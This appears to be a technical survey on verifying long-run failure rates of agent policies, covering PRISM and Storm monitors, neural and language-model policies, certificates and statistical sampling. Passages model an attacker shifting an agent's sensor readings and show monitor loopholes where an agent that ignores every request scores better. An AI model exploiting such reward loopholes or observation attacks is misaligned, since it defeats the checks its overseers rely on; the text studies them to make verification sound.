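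Several requirements may also have separate probability thresholds. Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish a joint reading, in which the same runs must satisfy all bounds, from a conjunctive reading, in which each bound has its own probability and different runs may satisfy different bounds. For example, an agent might dock right and, on reaching the busy zone, choose with equal probability to be always quick or always careful. Drops stay within 1% of steps on 70% of its runs, and quick steps make up at least 4% on 30% of its runs, but no run meets both bounds. Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the MDP under either reading, but exponential in the number of bounds under the conjunctive reading.

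*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) handles probability thresholds on reaching several sets of states with a linear program, whose unknowns are the expected numbers of times the strategy takes each action. LTL requirements reduce to this case through their accepting end components. For example, a designer might require F G ¬dropped with probability at least 0.5 and ¬dropped U served with probability at least 0.45. Docking left fails the second requirement, and docking right fails the first. An agent that docks left with probability 0.4 and then always acts carefully satisfies the two formulas with probabilities 0.52 and 0.456, so it meets both requirements.

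### Using existing tools

A modeller can write the monitor for unanswered requests directly in PRISM's language:

```
module monitor
  waiting : bool init false;
  [step] request -> (waiting'=true);
  [step] !request & answered -> (waiting'=false);
  [step] !request & !answered -> true;
endmodule

rewards "alarm"
  [step] waiting & request & !answered : 1;
endrewards
```

Here "request" and "answered" are formulas over the agent's variables, and all of the agent's transitions carry the action name "step".

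For MDPs, Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues (2023), in *MULTIGAIN 2.0*, present an extension of PRISM that combines several long-run average rewards, bounds on the share of time spent in given states, and one LTL formula. The query

`multi(R{"alarm"}max=? [ S ], P>=1 [ G F "maintenance" ])`

asks for the highest expected alarm rate among all strategies that never stop maintenance. The tool builds the product as usual and passes a linear program to an external solver. The LTL formula may contain "until" inside "always", so the strict version of the request requirement needs no monitor.

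Bals and colleagues tested the tool on square grids with randomly labelled cells. Tests with one reward to maximise, four different LTL formulas and two limits on shares of time took on average between 5 and 81 seconds on a 64 × 64 grid, and between 107 and 883 seconds on a 128 × 128 grid. Storm uses value iteration to handle several long-run averages more efficiently, but Bals and colleagues knew of no other tool that combines such averages with LTL and limits on shares of time.

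The rewards in these queries are averages over runs. The option `unichain` restricts the search to strategies whose long-run behaviour stays in a single end component, so the average agrees with the frequency on almost every run. The option `mlessmulti` handles strategies that would need unlimited memory. The user sets how many steps may pass on average between visits to an accepting state, and the tool computes how far it must relax the other bounds.

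Results from multi-objective tools should be checked a second time. In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) warn that current tools return inconsistent results on models with non-trivial end components, and they restrict their own method to models without them. Their method simulates many randomly chosen strategies, each stored as a 32-bit number. It can handle models too large for Storm and can expose violations in them, but because it may miss the worst strategy, it cannot show that there are none.

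### Errors in the monitor

A model checker uses whatever rewards the monitor defines, so a mistake in the monitor gives a precise value for the wrong quantity. Double counting is an easy mistake. Suppose a modeller adds a third monitor state, "alarm", gives it a reward of 1 and lets the monitor stay there until the next answer or request. The monitor may then count one late answer several times. For the always-fast agent, this raises the computed rate from 0.91% to 1.65%, so the agent appears to break a 1% limit that it actually meets.

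A monitor can also make the opposite error and miss a violation. No finite part of a run can show that the agent will never answer a request, so no monitor can detect violations of "the agent eventually answers every request". With the monitor for overlapping requests, an agent that can block new requests can leave the first one open forever without triggering an alarm. The original frequency formula is still satisfied in this case, because the violation occurs at only one position. Adding a deadline or the LTL requirement G(request → F answered) solves this problem.

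The score for drops per request has a similar loophole. If the agent can ignore a request and return to idle, the monitor subtracts 0.1 for the request but never adds 1 for a drop. An agent that ignores every request then scores −0.1/11 ≈ −0.0091, which is lower, and therefore better, than the always-careful agent's score. Adding 1 whenever a request does not lead to "served" in the next step raises that agent's score to +0.082.

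A monitor may also correctly check a requirement slightly different from the intended one. In von Essen and Jobstmann's example, an acknowledgement is useful only in the same step as the request or the step after. If a modeller reused that monitor to check that each acknowledgement comes before the next request, it would wrongly count an acknowledgement after five steps with no new request as a failure.

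One way to find such errors is to fix a policy and compare the monitor's alarm rate with the violation rate from Forejt and Krčál's weighted sum, which computes the formula's long-run frequency without a monitor. Under the always-fast policy, requests occur at 10% of positions and the formula fails for one in eleven of them, which matches the alarm rate of 0.91%. For ¬dropped U served, the weighted sum gives a violation rate of 11% but the alarm rate is only 0.92%, which exposes the mismatch. The test policy should sometimes answer late and sometimes not at all, because many faulty monitors would look correct under a policy that always answers in the next step.

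## Building the model from a neural network policy

Every method so far starts from a model with known transition probabilities, which a trained network does not provide. The network takes a description of the current state as input and returns an action or a probability for each action. To build a Markov chain, a modeller also needs a model of how the environment responds to each action and a way to combine it with the network.

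### Querying the policy state by state

In a small discrete environment, a tool can treat the network as a black box. COOL-MC, which connects reinforcement learning with Storm, takes an MDP written in PRISM's language, a trained policy and a property. It then builds the chain in five steps:

1. Start in the initial state.
2. Convert the state into the network's input format and query the network for an action.
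3. Look up the possible next states for this action in the MDP and add them to the chain with their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no new ones appear.
5. Pass the chain to Storm.

Suppose the request-serving agent's network always chooses the left dock and the careful action. At the start the network returns "left", so COOL-MC adds transitions to the quiet zone with probability 0.7 and to the idle state with probability 0.3. It never explores the right dock or the quick action. The network's architecture doesn't matter, and COOL-MC queries the network once for each state the policy can reach.

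If the policy randomises, step 3 has to include every action with positive probability and weight its next states by that probability. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) does this for policies that run on quantum circuits, where measurement makes the choice of action random. The resulting chain is exact only if the noise in the hardware is known. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes earlier work that always took the most likely action instead. The trained policy in our example is careful with 60% of requests, so this shortcut would treat it as always careful, and the computed drop rate would be 5% of requests instead of 11%.

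If the network chooses an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order. Its guarantee therefore covers the network together with this rule, and applies to the deployed agent only if the agent follows the same rule.

### What recent studies checked

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a network that orders blood platelets for a regional blood bank. Platelets expire within five days, so the state records the weekday, the pending order and the stock of each age. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but only 5,209 are both relevant to the query and reachable under the trained policy. Under this policy, the probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps is 2.9%, which the best possible strategy would reduce to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In about half of the cases where platelets run out, the stock falls from at least five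 units to zero without passing through a lower level that could serve as a warning.

Another study with the same main title, *COOL-MC* (2026), concerns maintaining three bridges over 20 years with a shared budget. The neural network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons, and the full MDP has 156,579 states.

| Event | States in the chain | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bridge fails | 27,856 | 3.55% | 51.1 s |
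| a bridge reaches critical condition | 13,766 | 11.9% | 20.1 s |
| a bridge reaches poor condition | 5,174 | 36.2% | 6.5 s |
| the budget runs out | 27,033 | 0.0001% | 56.6 s |

Each of these events has probability 0 under some strategy. The chains differ in size because COOL-MC stops exploring once it reaches a state that settles the query. A bridge reaches poor condition before it fails, so exploration stops earlier in the chain for poor condition.

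A policy's accuracy per state is a poor substitute for checking the chain. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models write the weights of small policy networks without training. One task was to complete two taxi jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than four units of fuel. One network satisfied this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. After the language model corrected many of the wrong actions, the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but satisfied the requirement with probability 0. The few remaining errors were on the taxi's route, while most of the earlier ones had not mattered.

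All these queries concern whether an event ever happens, in some cases before a deadline or another event, and none measures a long-run rate. A rate would make little sense in the bridge model, because a failed bridge stays failed and the model ends after 20 years. The platelet model, however, repeats its weekly cycle forever. Between 150 and 400 steps, the probability of a stockout grows by an average of 11.2% with every 25 additional steps. A constant risk per step would produce growth of about 10%, so the risk appears to be roughly constant. At two steps per day, the first stockout would come after about nine years on average.

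A blood bank that accepts rare stockouts might want to limit the long-run share of days without platelets. The same procedure can build a chain for this, but it must continue exploring after a stockout. If a tool stopped at the stockout state and gave it a self-loop, Storm would treat the first stockout as permanent and compute a long-run share of 100%. Solving the balance equations for the complete chain gives the correct share.

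Stopping early can also hide later failures. Gross checked whether six of the networks written for two taxi jobs could complete a third. All six completed the first two jobs with probability 1. Four also completed the third with probability 1, but the other two had probability 0 of completing it.

### Continuous states and intervals

Querying the network in every state is impossible if the state contains real numbers, such as a car's speed. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) groups the states into finitely many regions. For each region and action, it uses mixed-integer linear programming to bound the network's outputs, then uses those bounds to compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the network picks the action. If these two bounds are too far apart, it splits the region. The result is an interval MDP, in which each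 transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The highest probability of failure in the interval MDP is an upper bound on the true probability of failure.

Suppose the request-serving agent's network also reads the current load, and its probability of handling a request carefully varies between 0.5 and 0.7 depending on that load. If all loads form one region, the probability of a drop lies between 0.095 and 0.125. The upper value corresponds to 0.125/12 = 1.04% of steps in the busy zone, which is too high to prove a 1% limit. If we split the region at the point where the probability of careful handling is 0.6, and each request is equally likely to fall into either half, the upper bounds on the probability of a drop are 0.125 and 0.11. Their average is 0.1175, which corresponds to 0.98% of steps and is low enough to prove the limit.

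Bacci and Parker tested their method on three control tasks, using networks with two hidden layers. In one, a car must not hit the car in front. With fine octagonal regions, the bound on the probability of a collision within 7 steps was 3.1%, and the computation took 152 minutes. Coarser rectangular regions and some merging cut the computation to 29 minutes but raised the bound to 62%. For an inverted pendulum, they reached 6 steps with a bound of 5.7%, and for a bouncing ball, they reached 20 steps with a bound of 0. These horizons were typically the longest they could check within three hours.

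The guarantee covers every starting state in the chosen range, but only for this number of steps. Long-run rates are harder to bound because errors in the abstraction can repeat forever. Suppose a region contains both safe and unsafe states and some of its transitions lead back into it. The abstraction may then allow a run that stays unsafe forever, even if the real agent always leaves the unsafe states immediately. This would give only a trivial upper bound of 100% on the failure rate.

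### Distilled models

Another approach learns a smaller model along with the policy. An encoder network assigns each observation to one of finitely many codes, and the method learns the transitions between codes from experience. A second policy imitates the original one but takes only the codes as input, so a model checker can analyse it. The guarantee applies to this distilled policy, and only up to the error of the learned model.

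Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, cites research that makes this error measurable, but considers current estimates conservative and often static. These estimates assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. For example, a delivery robot trained mainly in one corridor may later discover a shortcut that its model predicts is safe because no forklift passed through during training. Delgrange therefore argues for updating the error estimates while the agent runs.

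With a discount factor γ, an error of ε per step can change a value by roughly ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for γ = 0.99. This calculation gives no bound for long-run rates, because they have no discount.

### Certificates

A certificate can give a guarantee over an infinite horizon without a finite model. It is a function that assigns a number to every state and satisfies an inequality at each step. To bound the probability of ever failing, a certificate V must be nonnegative, be at least 1 in every failure state, and have an expected value after one step that is no higher than its current value. The last condition makes V a supermartingale. The probability of ever failing from a state s is then at most V(s). For the trained policy, V can be 0.3 at the start, 0 in the quiet zone and 1 in the busy zone, which proves that the probability of the agent ever dropping a request is at most 0.3.

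*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) extend the idea to ω-regular properties, which include everything LTL can express. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects certificates with value functions, which many reinforcement-learning methods already learn. But ω-regular properties, like LTL, cannot limit how often failures happen.

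A frequency bound needs a different inequality. Let c(s) be 1 in "dropped" and 0 elsewhere. If a bounded function h satisfies

c(s) + E[h(next state)] ≤ g + h(s)

in every state, drops take up at most a fraction g of steps in the long run, with probability 1. The reason is that when one adds up the inequality along a run, nearly all values of h cancel, and the random deviations average out. For g = 0.01, the following values work for the trained policy:

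| State | h | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| quiet | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| idle | 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| request | 0.1 | 0.11 × 0.99 − 0.89 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 0.11 |
| dropped | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| served | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone can check the 1% limit from this table without solving the balance equations. If some choices are open, the inequality must hold for every action.

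In a continuous environment, a proof of the inequality has to cover infinitely many states. Researchers often train a second network to represent the certificate and then verify that network. Marzari and colleagues note that this shifts the burden of verification instead of removing it.

### Memory and partial observation

COOL-MC requires memoryless policies, but many networks use past observations. If a policy reads the last ten observations and each has six possible values, each state of the chain may have to include one of 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) histories. A recurrent network instead stores its memory as a list of numbers. With 64 numbers of 32 bits each, it has up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ memory states, so building the chain is feasible only if the network reaches very few of them.

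A small finite-state controller avoids this problem, even if the agent cannot see the full state. In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) pair each environment state with each of the controller's memory states, which gives a finite Markov chain that Storm can check in polynomial time. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1. The controller needs four memory states to move right three times and then alternate between two safe cells. The three moves all succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and if they do, the robot can stay safe forever.

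Finding a policy under partial observation is much harder than checking one. No algorithm can decide in general whether a policy exists that stays safe with more than a given probability. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore use sampling to propose actions, learn a controller from the proposals and check it with Storm. They verify the probability of avoiding bad states forever, but their chain could also be used to check a frequency bound.

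Checking still requires a model of what the agent cannot see. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) separates the model's states from the policy's input. The MDP moves between 717 numbered states, while the policy receives a list of 47 medical values for the current state.

### Attacks on what the agent observes

The separation between states and observations also makes it possible to model an attacker. Let B(s) be the set of observations that the attacker can show the agent in state s. In the attacked system, the attacker chooses an observation o from B(s), the policy reacts to it, and the environment responds from its true state:

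Δ′(s, o)(s′) = Σₐ π(a | o) · Δ(s, a)(s′).

If the sets B(s) are finite, this is an ordinary MDP in which the attacker chooses the actions. The minimum probability of satisfying a requirement is then guaranteed under every attack of this kind.

Suppose each request comes with a reading drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the network handles the request carefully if the reading is at least 0.4 and quickly otherwise. Without an attack, the agent acts quickly on 40% of requests. An attacker who can lower each reading by up to 0.05 can raise this to 45%. As calculated earlier, drops stay within 1% of steps as long as the agent acts quickly on at most 7 requests in 15, or 46.7%. The policy therefore tolerates a shift of 0.05 but not one of 0.07.

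A real network has no such simple threshold, so finding which actions an attacker can trigger is itself a verification problem. The step-wise tools that Marzari and colleagues survey address this problem. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier checks whether any bounded error in the sensor readings can make the network choose "forward". If a tool cannot rule out an action, the modeller can include that action among the attacker's choices, which keeps the guarantee valid but may weaken it.

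The attacker in this MDP knows the true state and can plan ahead, which is more than most real attackers can do. Replacing the attacker's choices with probabilities models random sensor noise, and using a lower-resolution sensor gives a new Markov chain. In the bridge study, replacing one bridge's exact rating with one of three values changed the probability of failure from 3.547% to 3.542%, so the policy hardly depends on the exact rating.

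### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model has no obvious state. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models whose states record the task, the agent's memory and its previous tool calls. Labels mark facts such as whether the user has logged in or whether private data has been exposed.

If the environment already has a PRISM model, a language model can take the place of the policy network. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turn each state into a prompt describing the situation and asking for one action. A parser reads the answer, and the PRISM model supplies the transition probabilities. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same answer, so the result does not cover an agent that samples its answers without a fixed seed.

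One of their tasks is to cross an icy grid without falling into a hole. Four of the five small models they tested fell in with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a trained network. The fifth never fell in, but it could not have reached the goal either, since it reached only four states and the shortest route passes through seven cells. Newer and larger models do far better at a related task. In Gross's study of written weights, every network that the two language models wrote for this grid reached the goal with the best possible probability, 82.2%.

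Querying a language model can be slow. One small reasoning model took more than four hours to produce a chain of 17 states. On a stock-trading task, another model took 678 seconds to produce 691 states. The probability of bankruptcy under its policy was 15%. The experiments, like the studies of trained networks, checked only whether a bad event ever happens.

For agents in open environments, researchers usually estimate the chain from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each state by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and counts the transitions between states. In its household example, the probability that an agent in the kitchen turns on the stove at the next step is 31/184, or about 17%. While the agent runs, PRISM computes the probability that it will stay safe, and ProbGuard adds a warning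 to the prompt if this probability is too low. The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour in household tasks by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without them.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) also models language-model agents with Markov chains, but its chains end in absorbing states, which they never leave. Such a chain can give the probability that an agent becomes unsafe within a given number of steps, but not a meaningful failure rate for an agent that recovers from failures.

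The choice of statements also matters, because if they leave out something that affects future behaviour, two different situations share one state. An agent that fails at 10% of steps in one situation and never in the other may then look like an agent that fails at 5% of steps in both. The long-run average can still be correct, but the model will underestimate how often many failures come close together.

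### How model errors affect long-run rates

Even if the states are right, a tiny error in a transition probability can greatly change a long-run rate. For example, suppose an agent moves between a safe region, where it never fails, and a bad region, where it fails at 10% of steps. If α is the probability per step of moving into the bad region and β is the probability of moving back, the agent spends α/(α + β) of its time in the bad region.

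| α | β | Time in the bad region | Failure frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 50% | 5% |
| 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 66.7% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 100% | 10% |

The transition probabilities differ from those in the first row by at most one in a million, yet the failure frequency ranges from 0% to 10%. A check over a short horizon would barely detect the difference, because an agent that starts in the safe region enters the bad region within 1,000 steps with a probability of at most 0.2% in all four cases. In general, an error of δ per step changes the probability of any event within k steps by at most kδ, but this bound becomes useless as k grows.

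Relative errors are a better guide to long-run rates. If an n-state chain can get from any state to any other, the Markov chain tree theorem expresses each state's long-run share as a quotient of sums whose terms are products of n − 1 transition probabilities. If every transition probability is correct to within a factor of 1 + ε, the shares are therefore correct to within a factor of (1 + ε)²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. In the example, if α and β may each be off by a factor of two, the failure frequency lies between 2% and 8%. The general bound is weak for large chains. With 5,209 states, as in the platelet chain, a relative error of 0.01% in each transition probability still allows the shares to change by a factor of 2.8. Most chains are far less sensitive, so it is more useful to enter a range for each uncertain probability and compute the best and worst results. Volk and colleagues show how to use Storm with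 interval MDPs.

No relative bound applies if the model omits a possible transition or includes an impossible one, because multiplying zero by any factor cannot give a positive probability. Models estimated from data are prone to this error. The sepsis model has about 17,900 combinations of patient state and treatment and relies on records of about 17,000 patients. Although each patient can contribute several steps, rare combinations may have little data. The records also date from 2001 to 2012, so the probabilities may not match current practice.

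ProbGuard avoids false zeros by adding one imaginary observation to every transition that the modeller considers possible. Suppose a log contains a million steps from each region of the drifting agent but no switch between the regions. Without the added observations, both estimated switching probabilities are 0, and the failure frequency is 0% or 10% depending on where the agent starts. With them, both probabilities are about one in a million and the failure frequency is 5%, but this figure comes entirely from the imaginary observations.

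Wang and colleagues had a related problem with self-driving cars, which tend to stay in the same state for a long time. Errors in single transitions could be amplified by a factor of between 10⁷ and 10⁸, so the general guarantee would have required far too much data. They dropped the added observations here and settled for a guarantee on a single reachability property. They used only 30 runs per scenario for their driving models, which they acknowledge is well below what certification would require.

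Sometimes it is easier to change the agent than to measure a rare transition more precisely. If an operator returns the drifting agent to the safe region every 10,000 steps, the agent spends about 0.5% of its time in the bad region and fails at about 0.05% of steps. Doubling α then raises the failure frequency to only 0.1%, and setting β to zero hardly changes it.

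## Estimating failure rates from simulated or recorded runs

Some environments have no reliable model, and some models have too many states for a computer to store. An engineer can still run the agent in a simulator, or read logs of its past behaviour, and count how often it fails. Statistical model checking generates random runs, checks the property on each, and uses the counts to compute an interval for the true probability that a run satisfies the property, at a confidence level such as 95%. If one repeated the procedure many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. D'Argenio and colleagues point out that memory use does not grow with the number of states, so the method can handle models with billions of them.

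### Counting failures in independent episodes

Suppose an agent works in separate episodes, each of which fails independently with the same unknown probability q. It then completes n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To support a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, n must be so large that an agent with q = 0.1% would pass this test with a probability of at most 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

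An operator therefore needs 2,995 episodes without a failure. For other small limits, the number is about 3 divided by the limit. An agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing that many episodes without a failure. This does not mean that q is below 0.1% with probability 95%. The calculation also assumes that the log records every failure. If it misses half of them, the same number of episodes with no logged failures supports only a limit of 0.2%.

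A test that allows one failure needs 4,742 episodes, and the operator has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose the operator plans 2,995 episodes, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,742, hoping to see no more. An agent with q = 0.1% then has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the operator can keep extending the test forever, this agent eventually passes with probability 1.

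Testing many policies also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Among 100 candidates that all fail in 0.1% of episodes, about five will pass. To keep the risk of any passing by luck at 5%, the operator can allow each test a 0.05% chance of error, which raises the requirement to 7,598 clean episodes per candidate. D'Argenio and colleagues divide the total allowed error probability in this way among the strategies they sample.

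Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than confirming a clean record. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to estimate any probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this gives 18,445 runs for a precision of one percentage point and 1.8 million for a tenth of a point. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, compare this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the size of the sample, not the size of the population. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of runs needed when failures are rare, because it doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, call the statistical methods that most checkers of unknown MDPs used at the time "quite naive".

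### Why a long-run frequency is harder

A finite run cannot determine a long-run frequency, because that frequency is a limit that does not depend on any finite number of initial steps. Successive steps also depend on each other, so 100,000 steps cannot be treated as 100,000 independent trials.

The drifting agent from the previous section has a long-run failure rate of 5%, but a long run can make it look much safer. It leaves the safe region with a probability of one in a million per step, so if it starts there, it stays for 100,000 steps with probability 90%. An analyst who treats those steps as independent trials would then conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.003%.

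In the busy zone, dependence between steps only slightly reduces how much the number of drops in a long run varies. The length of a log alone therefore does not determine how much evidence it contains.

### Regeneration cycles

Some systems repeatedly return to a state from which the future does not depend on the past. We can cut a long run of such a system into independent cycles at these returns. In the busy zone, we can start a new cycle at each request. Each cycle then contains the request, its outcome and an average of ten idle steps.

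Let D be the number of drops in a cycle and T its number of steps. The long-run drop rate is E(D)/E(T), which for the trained policy is 0.11/12, or 0.917%. To test the 1% limit, an analyst can compute D − 0.01 · T for each cycle. The mean of this quantity is negative exactly when the drop rate is below 1%. Its true mean here is 0.11 − 0.12 = −0.01, and its variance is

0.11 · 0.89 + 0.01² · 90 ≈ 0.107,

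where 90 is the variance of the number of idle steps. After m cycles, the standard error of the average is therefore 0.327/√m. About 2,900 cycles, or 35,000 steps, give an even chance of confirming the limit with 95% confidence. With 10,000 cycles, the chance is 92%.

These figures use the normal approximation, which is unreliable when a few rare cycles contain most of the failures. For the drifting agent, we can start a new cycle at every step in the safe region. Nearly every cycle then lasts one step and contains no failure, but one in a million lasts about a million steps and contains around 100,000 failures. A log without such a cycle gives an estimate of 0%. Regeneration is also hard to use when a policy reads real-valued sensors, because the system may never return to exactly the same state.

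A single long run visits only one closed component, so it cannot show how likely the others are. To check P(G^0.99 ¬dropped) ≥ 0.95, an operator needs many separate runs, each long enough to decide whether it meets the 1% limit. If these decisions were always right, 59 passing runs out of 59 would be enough for 95% confidence. If each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, the operator has to show that at least 96% of runs are judged to pass, which takes 74 passing runs out of 74.

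### Mixing times and minimum probabilities

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the probability of being in each state is close to its long-run share, whatever the starting state. A common threshold is a total variation distance of 1/4, meaning that the probability of being in any set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value. By this measure, the busy zone mixes in 2 steps and the drifting agent in about 350,000. Knowing the mixing time lets one work out how long a run has to be. For the drifting agent, even after 100 million steps, the estimate has a standard deviation of half a percentage point around the true rate of 5%.

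However, the mixing time is rarely known. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, consider it as hard to compute as the value being estimated. A general bound on it grows exponentially with the size of the model. Estimating the mixing time from the run is unsafe, because a run that never leaves the safe region appears to mix quickly.

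Daca and colleagues instead assume a lower bound on all positive transition probabilities. Their algorithm tracks the set of states that a run keeps revisiting. If one of those states had an exit from the set, the run would take it with at least the minimum probability at each visit. With a minimum of 0.01, the chance of missing an exit 500 times in a row is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. After about 500 visits to each state, one can be 99% confident that the set is a closed component. The algorithm may test several wrong sets before the run reaches a closed component, so it halves the permitted error with each new candidate.

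The smallest transition probability under the trained policy is 0.1, so if an agent has waited 44 times in the quiet zone without leaving, we can conclude with 99% confidence that it will never leave. If the smallest probability were one in a million, reaching the same conclusion would take 4.6 million steps.

To check LTL properties, Daca and colleagues run a Rabin automaton alongside the simulation and check whether the closed component is accepting. Their method took 3.8 seconds on a Bluetooth model with 569,000 states, compared with 261 seconds for numerical model checking. It timed out on a 39-state chain that produces many wrong candidates, while numerical model checking took 2 seconds.

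They also estimate long-run averages by bounding the error in every transition probability within the component. The resulting guarantee holds for finite samples but is extremely conservative. Their formula requires about 33 billion visits to each state of the busy zone to distinguish the trained policy's 0.917% from the 1% limit with 95% confidence. The regeneration test needs around 10,000 cycles, but it relies on a normal approximation and on knowing where the cycles begin.

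### What finite samples cannot establish

Without extra knowledge, no algorithm can give such guarantees for most LTL properties. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study algorithms that must find a nearly optimal policy with high probability in any environment. The number of samples may grow polynomially with the size of the environment and the required precision and confidence, but must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula exactly when there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always settled whether the formula holds. This condition is met by X X served, but not by F served or G ¬dropped.

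Their argument uses two environments that look almost the same. An agent has two actions, one of which leads to the goal with probability p and the other to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which action is the good one. Until the agent has left its starting state once, it can only guess, and N attempts all leave it there with probability (1 − p)^N. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, it needs

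N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 5%, this is 2,302 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment. In tests of existing learning algorithms, Yang and colleagues found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

Checking a fixed policy has the same difficulty. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin that has only landed on tails. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise. No finite number of tosses can rule out a tiny chance of heads.

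Switching from LTL to frequencies does not help. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) notes that long-run average rewards also cannot be learned with such guarantees. For example, the drifting agent's failure rate depends on whether the agent can ever leave the safe region, which cannot be determined from a short log.

Yang and colleagues list several ways to deal with this problem. An analyst can restrict the property to a fixed number of steps, or assume a known minimum transition probability or a known time to reach the steady state. The analyst can also accept whatever interval the data supports, even if it is the trivial one from 0 to 1.

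### Unknown decision processes

If some choices are still open, sampling has to estimate the best or worst case over all strategies. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) does this for the probability of reaching a set of states, given a minimum transition probability. Earlier methods with PAC guarantees would have taken longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states. This method often gives reasonably precise results within minutes.

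*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to long-run averages. If each drop earns a reward of 1, the maximum average reward is the worst-case expected drop rate. The algorithm simulates the MDP, estimates its transition probabilities and identifies likely end components. For each component, it computes lower and upper bounds on the best average reward. It then adds a "stay" action, which represents remaining in the component forever and collecting that average. This turns the task into a reachability problem, whose solution is used to identify which components need more samples.

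Within 30 minutes, the upper and lower bounds came within 0.1 of each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, on 9 of 15 benchmarks. On an 809-state model whose true value is 0, the upper bound was still 0.53. All 15 converged within about ten minutes under the added assumption that every possible successor of a frequently sampled action had already been observed, which slightly increases the risk of error. Even a gap of 0.1 is far too wide to verify a 1% drop limit.

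Kueffner and colleagues found a flaw in the proofs for this algorithm and most related methods, including one for LTL. These algorithms compute an interval, stop if it is narrow enough, and otherwise collect more data and try again. Each attempt uses the full error budget, which is the same mistake an operator makes by extending a failed test. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the existing programs reliably fail, probably because Hoeffding's inequality gives much wider intervals than necessary. Of the earlier methods they know of, only the one by Ashok and colleagues divides the error budget among the attempts, and its original program had a bug in this step.

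Their remedy is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every sample such that, with 95% probability, all the intervals are correct at once, so an analyst can stop at any time. The intervals are only slightly wider, because their width shrinks like √(log log n / n) instead of √(1/n). In tests on reachability problems, their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. The user must still know which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum transition probability.

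### Rare failures

An agent that always acts carefully drops three given requests in a row with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Estimating this probability by direct simulation with a standard error one tenth as large takes about 800,000 runs.

Importance sampling makes the failure more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the simulator drops each request with probability 0.5 instead of 0.05. Three drops in a row then occur in one run out of eight. Each such run has a weight of (0.05/0.5)³ = 0.001, so the expected estimate is 0.125 × 0.001 = 0.0125%, which is the true failure rate. About 700 runs give the same precision as 800,000 direct ones.

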